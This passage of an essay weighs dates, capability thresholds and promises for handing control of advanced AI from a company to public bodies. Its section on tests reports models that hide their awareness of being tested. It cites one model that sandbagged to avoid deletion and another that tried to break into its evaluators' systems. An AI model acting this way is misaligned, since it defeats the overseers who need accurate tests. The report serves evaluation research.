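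Only the company can tell when the third ends. In an appendix to the February policy, Anthropic promised that if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model, it would hold back its own until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic made a similar promise that applies if all its competitors have strong protections. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when caution would be most valuable. Anthropic can also rewrite the terms. The chief executive and a senior safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

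The second reason is the best of the five, since anyone can see whether a law has passed. A steward that waits only for a national law could work for one and might get it within a few years. But if it waits until every serious rival in the world has accepted the same limits, it depends on the more ambitious forms of global agreement, which Amodei himself has called unlikely. That condition is precise enough to satisfy Kant's wish for exact drafting, but it could still postpone a handover forever.

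## Fixed dates and sunset clauses

A fixed date is the simplest external trigger, meaning an event set in advance that brings a reform into force whether or not the holder of power agrees at the time. A steward that waits for every serious rival to accept the same limits may wait for ever. If it has agreed to share control on 1 January 2031, that day will arrive whatever the rivals do, though somebody can usually move the date of the reform.

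### Who has to act

Most powers continue until someone ends them, so critics have to raise the matter and win a majority, while the holder doesn't have to do anything. Under a sunset clause, a power or law lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it, so the holder's side has to do that work instead.

Suppose a parliament has two chambers that must both agree to any law, and each independently has an even chance of wanting an emergency power to end. If the power is permanent, it ends only when both chambers vote to end it, which has a one in four chance of happening. If the power lapses on a set date, it survives only when both vote to keep it, so it has a three in four chance of ending. The chambers hold the same opinions in both cases, but with a set date, whoever holds the power loses it if the chambers disagree.

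Under a sunset clause, the holder of a power also has to ask for more time. Kant's king could consider reform each year in private, and his subjects would learn that he had decided against it only when no reform came. A ruler whose powers expire in March has to explain before then why he still needs them, and people can compare his reasons with the ones he gave last time.

A sunset clause helps whoever gains when the law lapses, which is sometimes the steward. If a legislature gives an AI regulator powers that expire after four years, the regulator has to campaign to renew them while the companies wait. A handover date should therefore end the steward's exclusive control without making the powers of the body that takes over expire too.

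A sunset clause also has to leave a workable arrangement in place. When a surveillance law expires, the police go back to ordinary warrants. There is no earlier arrangement to return to when a steward's control of advanced AI expires, so setting a date without naming who takes over would probably just start a dispute.

### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose a power runs for a fixed term, and each attempt to renew it succeeds with probability r. The holder gets one term for certain. With probability r it gets another, and its prospects are then the same as they were at the start. If E is the expected number of terms, then

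E = 1 + rE, so E = 1/(1 − r).

The table shows what this means for terms of four years.

| Chance that each renewal succeeds (r) | Expected terms | Expected years | Chance of lasting beyond year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 40 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 80 | 77% |

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the power last five times as long on average. Cutting the term to two years only halves its expected life, if r stays the same. But legislators may come to approve frequent renewals routinely, without reading them, which would raise r.

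Outsiders who don't know r are likely to underestimate how long such powers last. Suppose half of all holders face r = 0.5 and the other half r = 0.9. The average r is 0.7, which suggests that the powers last about 13 years. The true average is 24 years, because the holders with r = 0.9 keep their powers for so long.

The chance of renewal may also rise with time. If the legislature has a one in two chance of refusing the first renewal, one in four the second, one in eight the third, and so on, the holder has about a 29% chance of keeping the power forever, even though the legislature could refuse each time. A company whose systems and political influence grow each year might face odds like these.

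These odds depend mostly on who decides. If the holder can renew its own term, r is close to 1 and the date has almost no effect. A company's voluntary policy has this defect as long as the company can rewrite it. A legislature can lower r by requiring a two-thirds majority, or the consent of the people waiting for the transfer. It can also cap the number of renewals. With r = 0.9 and at most two renewals, the expected time falls from 40 years to about 11, and the power can't last more than 12 years unless somebody changes the cap.

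### Trusteeship before 1945

Political trusteeship is the closest historical parallel to a steward that promises to hand over power later. After the First World War, the League of Nations put former German colonies and Ottoman provinces under the administration of victorious states, an arrangement called a mandate. Article 22 of the League's Covenant provisionally recognised some of the Ottoman communities as independent nations, but subjected them to outside advice and assistance "until such time as they are able to stand alone". The article set a readiness condition, a requirement that must be met before the change takes place, but no date. The states in charge reported every year to a commission in Geneva, which could question them but couldn't make them leave.

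Iraq became independent in 1932. The commission had by then drawn up general conditions for ending a mandate, such as a settled government that could keep order and protect minorities. Some members doubted that Iraq met them, but Britain, which held the mandate, vouched for the country. Iraq appears to have passed when it did largely because Britain wanted it to. Britain also had a treaty that preserved its alliance with Iraq and its air bases there, so it gave up less than it seemed to. In August 1933, Iraqi soldiers massacred Assyrian villagers at Simele.

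South Africa wanted to stay in South West Africa, now Namibia, which it had held since 1920. The UN General Assembly declared the mandate over in 1966, and the International Court of Justice held in 1971 that South Africa's presence was illegal, but Namibia did not become independent until 1990. Article 22 had allowed South Africa to govern the territory as part of its own and did not mention independence. The case is therefore weak evidence about readiness conditions, but it is better evidence that a supervisor that cannot enforce its decisions can also wait a long time.

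The Kuomintang, the Chinese nationalist party, applied a readiness condition to its own country. In 1906 Sun Yat-sen, who later founded the party, led a revolutionary league that promised three years of military rule followed by six under a provisional constitution. Sun's 1924 plan, the *Fundamentals of National Reconstruction*, replaced these fixed periods with conditions. Under "political tutelage", the party would govern while it taught people to govern themselves. A county would qualify for self-government once it had counted its population, surveyed its land, organised its police, built roads and trained its people to use their political rights. A national assembly would adopt a constitution when more than half of the provinces had finished.

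In 1929 the Kuomintang, by then in power, restored a deadline, saying that tutelage would end in 1935. It missed the date. It published a draft constitution in 1936 and called an assembly for that November, then postponed it for a year. Japan invaded in July 1937, before the assembly could meet. The assembly finally met in 1946, and the constitution took effect in December 1947. The following spring the assembly gave the president emergency powers for the period of the communist rebellion, which outlasted the party's rule on the mainland and ended in Taiwan only in 1991.

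The party had real reasons for delay. It never controlled the whole country, it was fighting the communists, and Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931. But it had set the date itself and could move it at will, so r was close to 1. Its excuses would have been easier to judge if it had needed an independent body to accept them.

### Ten years for Somaliland

In November 1949 the UN General Assembly decided that Italy's former colony of Somaliland would become independent ten years after the Assembly approved an agreement for its administration. Italy returned to run it in 1950, and the Assembly approved the agreement that December. The Assembly later brought the date forward, and Somaliland became independent on 1 July 1960, five months before the original deadline.

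This case differed from the Chinese one in more than its fixed date. Italy had lost the war and renounced its colonies, so it held the territory on the UN's terms and couldn't extend its own stay. An advisory council of three other states monitored Italy's administration from Mogadishu. The Somali Youth League, a nationalist party, pressed for independence throughout. The transfer also happened in stages. From 1956 Somalis had an elected legislature and a government of their own, so they could learn by exercising some of the power they were about to receive.

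Comparison with other trust territories suggests that the date mattered less than it seems. Cameroon and Togo, which France administered without a fixed date, became independent earlier in 1960. In 1954 a UN mission suggested that Tanganyika, now part of Tanzania, could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain resisted setting a timetable, yet Tanganyika was independent by the end of 1961. By then nationalist movements and the cost of keeping colonies were ending colonial rule across much of Africa.

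Somaliland would probably have become independent around 1960 anyway. But nobody could have known this in 1950, when most colonial officials expected to stay for decades. The date protected the Somalis in case the pressure for independence never came. It also gave Italy a reason to start training its successors at once.

In December 1960 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, its declaration on ending colonial rule, by 89 votes to none. Nine states abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. The resolution declares that inadequate preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence", and calls for immediate steps to transfer power. The words "never" and "immediate" make it hard to read the resolution as ruling out only insincere appeals to unpreparedness, though "pretext" alone could mean that. The resolution leaves much less room than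 Kant did for circumstances to justify delay.

It set no date, however, and the Assembly could not enforce it. Portugal kept Angola and Mozambique until 1975, after a coup in Lisbon.

The resolution also has limited application to AI. A colonised people had a right to govern itself, well or badly, and would bear most of the consequences. A public body that took over decisions about advanced AI would exercise power over many other people, who would suffer if it did the job badly. Those people have a right to a competent body, and the resolution's argument against preparedness tests does not address that right. But they have the same complaint against an incompetent or self-interested company.

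### How often sunset clauses end anything

Legislatures have used sunset clauses widely, and they usually renew what is due to expire. Texas has reviewed its state agencies under a sunset law since 1977, and an agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. After several hundred reviews, the legislature has abolished a few dozen agencies outright and merged a similar number into others. Most agencies survive, though often with changes.

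The date also gives leverage to anyone who can block a renewal, whether or not they care about the power being renewed. In 2017 the leader of the Texas Senate held up a routine bill that would have kept the state's medical board in existence. He wanted the governor to call a special session on other matters, including a law about which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called one, and the board survived. A steward's renewal could likewise be held up by a dispute unrelated to how it managed AI.

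The USA PATRIOT Act shows several ways an expiry date can fail. Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set sixteen of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The arithmetic above does not account for renewals that remove the expiry date altogether.

Section 215, which let investigators obtain business records with a secret court order, was one of the two that kept an end date. Congress extended it nine times, sometimes for only a few weeks, with a brief gap in 2015. It lapsed in March 2020, except for investigations already under way, when the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on a renewal. Congress had granted the power for four years, and it lasted more than eighteen. It ran for ten terms, the number the formula gives for r = 0.9, though a single case can't establish a probability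 and these terms varied greatly in length.

For much of this time the public did not know what Congress was renewing. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect the telephone records of huge numbers of Americans. Congress had extended the power for four years in 2011. At the next deadline, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection and restored the rest. So sunset clauses may do more good than a count of expired laws suggests, because they give legislators a regular occasion to change a power they don't want to abolish. But a deadline prompts a useful review only if the reviewers know what the holder of the power has been doing. With AI, that would require access to the models a steward keeps for internal use as well as those it sells.

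### The European Union's high-risk rules

The European Union (EU) had to choose between a date and a readiness condition when it postponed part of its AI Act. The postponed rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI in listed uses such as biometrics, education and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The rules restrain the companies that sell and use these systems, but they don't transfer control of the most advanced models, which the Act covers in a separate chapter that kept its own timetable. The postponement is therefore evidence about dates and readiness conditions, and only indirectly about handovers of control.

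The rules for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and those for products a year later. The easiest way for companies to show compliance is to follow harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

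In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the timing depend on when companies had adequate support, which could include standards, common specifications and its own guidelines. The rules for listed uses would apply six months after the Commission decided that this support was available, and those for products twelve months after. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, explains that the existence of standards alone would not have started these periods, because the Commission also had to confirm that the support was adequate. The proposal also set backstop dates, by which the rules would take effect even if the Commission had not made that decision. These were 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

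This design is much better than an open readiness condition, because its condition could only bring the rules forward. The Commission made this point in a presentation to member states, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). It argued that the original timetable had not matched the time implementation needed, and that the end dates provided a safeguard and predictability. If the Commission had not acted by 2 June 2027, a decision would no longer make sense for the listed uses, and the December date would apply.

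Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties*, reported that member states complained that the plan lacked clear criteria, predictability and enough involvement of national authorities. Denmark, which was chairing the Council's work, asked governments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025) whether they preferred the Commission's trigger, a trigger with a stronger role for member states in judging readiness, or a timetable independent of readiness. Bulgaria chose the second option, which would still have tied the timing to readiness, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026).

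KI Bundesverband (2026), a German association of AI companies, broadly welcomed the package but similarly objected that companies can't plan around a decision whose timing is entirely up to the Commission. It asked for fixed dates in the law. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty, and Denmark supported definitive deadlines.

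Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines* that by January a compromise text had removed the Commission's power to start the rules early. The Council adopted this position on 13 March. Five days later, two parliamentary committees backed fixed dates by 101 votes to 9, citing predictability and legal certainty (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), sets the dates at 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

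These are the Commission's backstop dates, the latest the trigger allowed. By keeping them and removing the trigger, legislators gave up only the chance that the rules would apply sooner. They probably lost little, since the standards bodies had published only one of the standards by October 2026. But companies that asked for certainty also got the longest delay on offer. There was still a good argument against the trigger, because the Commission would have judged whether its own guidelines were adequate, and companies that have to obey the rules help write the standards.

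### What the postponement allows

During the delay, some of the Act's protections have no effect even though they are already in force. The Commission told member states that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed part applies, so related provisions, such as article 86 on explaining decisions to the people they affect, don't yet cover anyone. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quoted Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a campaign group, who warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. Pingen reports that the EU's data protection authorities also feared for fundamental rights and suggested keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency.

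Each extra month of delay also lets companies bring more systems under a permanent exemption. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A law that postpones a duty could follow Kant's limit on new acquisitions by exempting only systems that were on sale when legislators announced the delay.

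The original date did have some effect. Because the rules would have applied automatically on 2 August 2026, supporters of delay had to get a new law through the Parliament and the Council in about eight months. That law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. But the date couldn't prevent a delay that a large majority wanted.

The new dates may not hold either. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) added a recital, part of the statement of reasons before the binding articles, saying that the Commission should have support ready in time "to avoid further delays". The final law has a similar recital but sets no penalty for being late. Denmark had asked for guidance at least six months before the rules apply, which would have shown by June 2027 whether the preparations were on course. Raposo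 (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that Brussels only gave itself more time. Even someone who likes the rules could agree with the complaint about time. If most standards are still missing in late 2027, the argument for delay that succeeded in 2026 can be made again.

### When the date comes and nobody is ready

The obvious objection to a fixed date is that it may force a transfer that nobody can carry out properly. The Belgian Congo is the usual example. In January 1960 Belgium agreed that the colony would become independent on 30 June. The country had fewer than thirty university graduates, and its army had no Congolese officers. The soldiers mutinied within a week of independence, and the province of Katanga declared its secession on 11 July.

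Five months was plainly too short, but Belgium had earlier rejected a much longer period. In 1955 the Belgian academic A. A. J. van Bilsen proposed a thirty-year plan for emancipation, which many of his compatriots thought reckless. Accepting such a plan would have required Belgium to start training officers and administrators at once. Instead, it refused to set a distant date and ended up with a near one, having made almost no preparation. A steward that puts off all planning because the world isn't ready could face the same situation if, for instance, a disaster led a government to seize its models within a week.

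Somaliland had a working legislature and ten years to prepare for independence, but its democracy lasted only nine years before the army took power in 1969. The deadline is hard to blame, because many new states without one also had coups. Still, the case shows that a decade of preparation does not guarantee a lasting democracy.

The earlier numerical illustration suggests how much preparation matters if a law fixes the handover at year ten and the other figures stay the same, including yearly damage of 3. If preparation removes a tenth of the danger each year, the total discounted loss is about 45, slightly worse than the 42 that results if the same steward chooses the best moment, year 15. If nobody prepares, the loss is about 84, which is worse than the 60 that results if the steward never hands over.

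On these numbers, a fixed date does little harm if it makes people prepare, but serious harm if it doesn't. It is better than endless control only if preparation removes at least about 5% of the danger each year. As before, this result depends on discounting later losses.

The remedy is to require preparation before the date. A law could require the steward to let the successor make some binding decisions in the second year and more in the fourth, as the Somali legislature did before independence. If the successor was still unprepared, an outside body could grant a single extension of fixed length, and the steward could lose something during it, such as permission to train larger models. Without such a penalty, the steward would gain time by preparing its successor badly. A date can also force the parties to negotiate about control instead of transferring it, as in the interim agreements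 that set up the satellite organisation Intelsat.

Even a well-designed date stays the same however fast the technology changes. The 2030 date in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft will arrive whether AI has stalled by then or become more capable than its makers. Ten years might have seemed a short wait for a handover in 1950, when colonial administrators grew no more powerful from one year to the next, but a steward of advanced AI could gain enough power in that time to ignore the date or make sure that the legislature renews the steward's term.

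## Capability thresholds

A capability threshold ties a duty or a transfer of power to a stated level of AI ability. Unlike a fixed date, it takes effect sooner if models improve quickly. If progress stalls, the steward keeps control for longer, but of less dangerous systems. A threshold is also more definite than a promise to wait until public institutions are ready, because a model is easier to test than the state of the world. These advantages depend on details that are easy to get wrong.

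### Four choices in a threshold

Whoever drafts a threshold has to decide what to measure, who measures it, what happens when a model crosses the threshold, and who can change the definition. For example, a law might require a company to share control of any model that can complete a month of research without human help.

Testers can't measure research ability in general, so they would have to use a proxy, such as a set of sample projects. A company could train its model on similar projects and pass without having built a good researcher. Another model might fail the projects and still be able to break into a power grid. Cruder measures, such as the computing power used in training, are harder to dispute but less directly related to the danger.

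If the company runs the tests, it judges its own case, as Kant's ruler did. It can get the answer it wants without lying, by putting off testing or by giving the model too little time and poor tools and then reporting the low score. Outside testers have less reason to delay or weaken the tests, but they usually need the company's permission to examine the model.

The consequence of crossing a threshold may be too weak to matter, for instance if the company only has to write a report. But a company that stands to lose its most valuable product will dispute every test, and a government that relies on that product may take its side. Several smaller transfers, each with its own threshold, would give the company less reason to dispute each test.

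The power to change the threshold's definition probably matters most, because whoever has it can undo everything else. A steward could raise the threshold whenever a model came close to it. Freezing the definition would also be a poor solution, since hardly anyone in 2020 could have written a sensible test for the models of 2026. A fair compromise would be to allow changes only if the body due to receive control agreed to them.

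### OpenAI's clause with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft put a threshold of this kind into one of the largest contracts in AI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract used nearly the same words, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

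OpenAI also kept the right to decide when it had reached this level. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the company: "The board determines when we've attained AGI". The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and the Charter describes its main duty as one to humanity. Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI, so investors could profit from lesser systems but would have no claim on the most powerful ones.

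The definition is less exact than it sounds. Suppose a system outperforms people at 70% of paid tasks, and those tasks account for 40% of wages. It outperforms humans at most work measured by tasks but not by wages. The definition also leaves unclear whether manual work counts, since a program can't lay bricks by itself.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, though it never declared that it had. Fortune (2025) reported that people saw this power as a way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely, based on a model that was merely high-performing.

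OpenAI and Microsoft apparently tried to make their vague definition of AGI more precise by adding a profit threshold. In December 2024, The Information reported on an unpublished 2023 agreement (quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under the agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* treats the profit figure as an addition to the older definition and notes that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

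Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, although the "ability" to earn $100 billion is still a forecast. But the change also weakened the clause's original purpose, because investors would now lose their claim only once the technology could pay them in full. A system could alarm every government and still not count as AGI because it earned too little.

On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced a deal that let it reorganise as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the new terms, any declaration of AGI by OpenAI "will now be verified by an independent expert panel". Fortune called this a win for Microsoft. TechRadar pointed out that it was still unclear who would choose the panel and how it would decide. On the published terms, the panel could only check a declaration OpenAI had made, so OpenAI could prevent a finding of AGI by not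 making one.

The October terms also reduced the effect of an AGI declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even for models built after AGI. Its rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, would last "until either the expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first". Verification would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but the companies announced no date on which the revenue share would end without verification.

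According to The Decoder, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. He and OpenAI's chief scientist also planned to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" at that point. A company can't fail to meet a goal it defines only on reaching it, so nobody could use such a goal to hold the company accountable.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it published a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people about their partnership. The companies wrote that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026).

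Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI did not mention AGI in the announcement. Altman had published new company principles the day before, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observed that they gave AGI less weight than the Charter had.

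Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They seem right, because verification of AGI could no longer end either the payments or Microsoft's exclusivity. OpenAI did not say what had happened to the separate limit on research rights.

| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What AGI would end |
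|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to the technology from then on |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI | The same |
| October 2025 | A definition the companies did not publish | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, the revenue share and research rights |
| April 2026 | No announced definition | Nobody | Nothing announced |

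### Rewriting a threshold before it binds

The clause lasted nearly seven years without taking effect. In that time the companies changed what it measured, who judged it and what followed from it, and then removed it. They were the only parties to the contract, so no one else could stop them. For most of the period outsiders couldn't read it. The 2019 wording became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission.

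That trial did not settle what counts as AGI either. The Information reported that the judge told the jury "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail.

Companies often renegotiate contracts, and the original terms of this one made it very hard for either side to plan, so it would be unfair to treat the amendment as a scandal. OpenAI gave "greater predictability" as a benefit of the new terms, which rely on dates. European legislators made a similar choice when they replaced a readiness condition with fixed dates in the AI Act. People with money at stake seem to prefer a fixed date to a threshold they would have to argue about.

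The case is also weak evidence about handovers, because the clause governed commercial rights. If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2024, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's best technology, OpenAI would have held it more exclusively, and no public body would have gained a vote. The case does support the narrower conclusion that a threshold lasts only as long as the people who can rewrite it want to keep it. A threshold in a statute would be harder to remove than one in a private contract, but a legislature could still remove it.

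### Thresholds that leave control where it is

AI companies also use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they will respond as models become more dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic made the weights of its model Claude Opus 4 harder to steal and blocked more requests about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it added these protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons.

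That was a sensible way to handle an unclear result. But the company bound by such a threshold also writes it and can change it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

The European Union's AI Act uses a cruder measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. By this estimate, training a model with 300 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

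A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and a model can't change the result by behaving differently. The measure will miss models that gain dangerous abilities with less computing power, so the Act also lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Companies can lobby over it but can't rewrite it themselves, so it is sturdier than the AGI clause or any company framework.

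However, crossing the threshold doesn't by itself transfer any decision to anyone. The developer has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Some of these duties even strengthen the developer's control, since a company that guards its weights better will let fewer people near them. The Commission has separate powers to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, which allow it to overrule a steward.

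### Rising capability as a reason to wait

A more capable model can affect more people's lives, so those people have a stronger claim to a say in how its owner uses it. But the owner can also argue that a mistake in transferring a more capable model would be worse. Both sides can therefore cite the same test result, either as the signal for a handover or as a new reason to delay it.

OpenAI's founders expected something like this from the beginning. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI has since published in its own defence, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open", referring only to sharing scientific results. Musk replied "Yup", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

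By the following year the founders were negotiating over a new company, and Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI. Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, wrote to him that as the company made real progress he would retain "absolute control of the company despite current intent to the contrary". They wanted more power for themselves, but they had noticed that a person can sincerely intend to give up control of something that doesn't exist yet and change his mind once it does.

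Brockman and Sutskever had already proposed a remedy, which was to set a date for sharing power. The Verge's account of the trial exhibits describes notes from August 2017 by Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk. According to the notes, the two men wanted a guarantee that power over the company would be spread more widely after an initial two or three years, whatever happened to them. Musk told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company. In September he wrote that he would have control at first but that "this will change quickly", without saying when.

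Rising capability does not change the decision to delay if it raises the damage from an unprepared handover and the yearly damage from unaccountable control by the same proportion. The earlier numerical example set the first at D = 100 and the second at h = 3, and gave next year's losses 0.95 times the weight of today's. With no preparation, the steward waits as long as h is below 5% of D, which is 5 in this example. If a better model doubles both kinds of damage, h rises to 6 and the threshold to 10, so the steward still waits.

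Expected growth does make a difference. Suppose both figures will rise by 3% a year as models improve. The total cost of keeping control for ever is then

3 / (1 − 0.95 × 1.03) ≈ 140,

compared with 60 when nothing grows. Handing over today costs 100, so the steward should do it at once. But if only the danger of a handover grows, and unaccountable control does no more harm than before, keeping control for ever still costs 60 and the steward should never let go.

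The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a company that answers to nobody becomes more harmful as its models improve. It probably does, since the abilities that make mistakes dangerous also make misuse of power dangerous. A steward that counts only the growing risk of a transfer ignores the growing risk of keeping control itself.

Legislators could reduce this problem by setting the first threshold low, so that a public body would gain experience with fairly ordinary models before it had to handle the most dangerous ones.

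### Tests that models recognise as tests

A threshold also depends on testers being able to find out what a model can do, and this has become harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed that it recognized a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. A tester who relied on the model to mention its suspicions would have missed most of them.

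AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often recognise tests too. Unrealistic data or tool responses can give a test away. Evaluators could rely more on monitoring models at work. The monitor, often another AI model, reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent uses to plan them. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

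When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the most obvious damage is to alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, because it can behave well for the test. Although a model can't display abilities it lacks in a capability test, it can hide those it has, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

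Models also cheat, so a high score may not reflect the ability the test was supposed to measure. AISI gives an extreme example. Its staff had accidentally made a cyber test impossible to solve, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems.

A model that cheats on a capability test could trigger the handover too early, so the steward would have strong reason to expose it. A model that sandbags would delay the handover, which would benefit the steward even if it had done nothing wrong. The steward might still look for hidden abilities, because it needs to know what it is selling and whether the model is safe. But once a test found none, it would have less reason than the successor to keep looking.

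Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to models, including their internal workings. Without it, governments may soon struggle to verify developers' claims about loss of control. A steward that controls this access also partly controls whether anyone can show that its model has crossed a threshold.

Testing can also stop. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people outside the task. It could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. The pause was prudent, but a handover that depended on one of those tests would have had to wait.

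A law could deal with some of this by deciding in advance what an unclear result means. Anthropic tightened its protections in 2025 without waiting for proof, and legislators could likewise require a steward to share control unless it showed that its model was below the threshold. The steward would object, largely correctly, that nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, especially one it may be hiding, so such a rule would bring most handovers forward. Computing power would be a useful second trigger, since a model cannot lower it by underperforming on tests, and a backstop date would still require the handover if every test failed.

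## Handover commitments

A threshold or a date can establish that a handover is due, but by then the steward may be strong enough to refuse. A handover commitment is a promise to transfer power to a stated recipient at a stated time or event. A steward can easily make such a promise in good faith while the transfer is years away, but keeping it is much harder once the transfer is due.

### Why a sincere promise may fail

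Suppose a company promises to hand over control of its models in five years. If the models improve as it hopes, control will be worth far more by then. The people who could punish it for refusing may also be weaker, because its customers, and perhaps the government, will have come to depend on it. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which someone wants others to rely on his promise, but they can see that he will later do better by breaking it.

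Sincerity doesn't guarantee that a promise will be kept. The executives who made it may have left, and their successors may answer to shareholders who never liked it. Those who remain may honestly change their minds, as two of OpenAI's founders warned Elon Musk he might.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used the commitment problem to explain why European elites gave poorer men the vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they considered a ruling class facing unrest, which could promise to tax itself and spend the money on the poor. But unrest is usually temporary, and once it had passed the elite would have no reason to keep paying. The poor could foresee this, so the promise would not satisfy them. The vote was more convincing because it let the poor set taxes themselves after the unrest ended.

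An elite under constant threat can therefore make believable promises without sharing power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggested that imperial Germany was such a case, since its labour movement was strong enough to remain a threat. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico doubt that fear explains the British reforms. They argue that much of the elite wanted a wider electorate because it would push politicians to provide public services. The commitment problem exists whichever account is right about Britain.

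Public pressure on AI companies is probably closer to a riot than to a permanent labour movement, because it rises after an incident and then fades. A company that promises, while pressure is high, to share control later is like the elite that promises to pay later. Giving a public body a binding vote immediately would be more like extending the franchise.

### What a credible promise needs

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the timing matters. Suppose control is worth 10 to the steward today and its value grows by 30% a year. If the steward refuses to hand over control, other people can impose a penalty, which is 40 today and shrinks by 10% a year. The steward keeps its promise as long as the penalty exceeds the gain from refusing. In the last column, the steward instead transfers a fifth of its control each year and can't take it back.

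| Year | Penalty for refusing | Gain from refusing a single handover | Gain from refusing to continue in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
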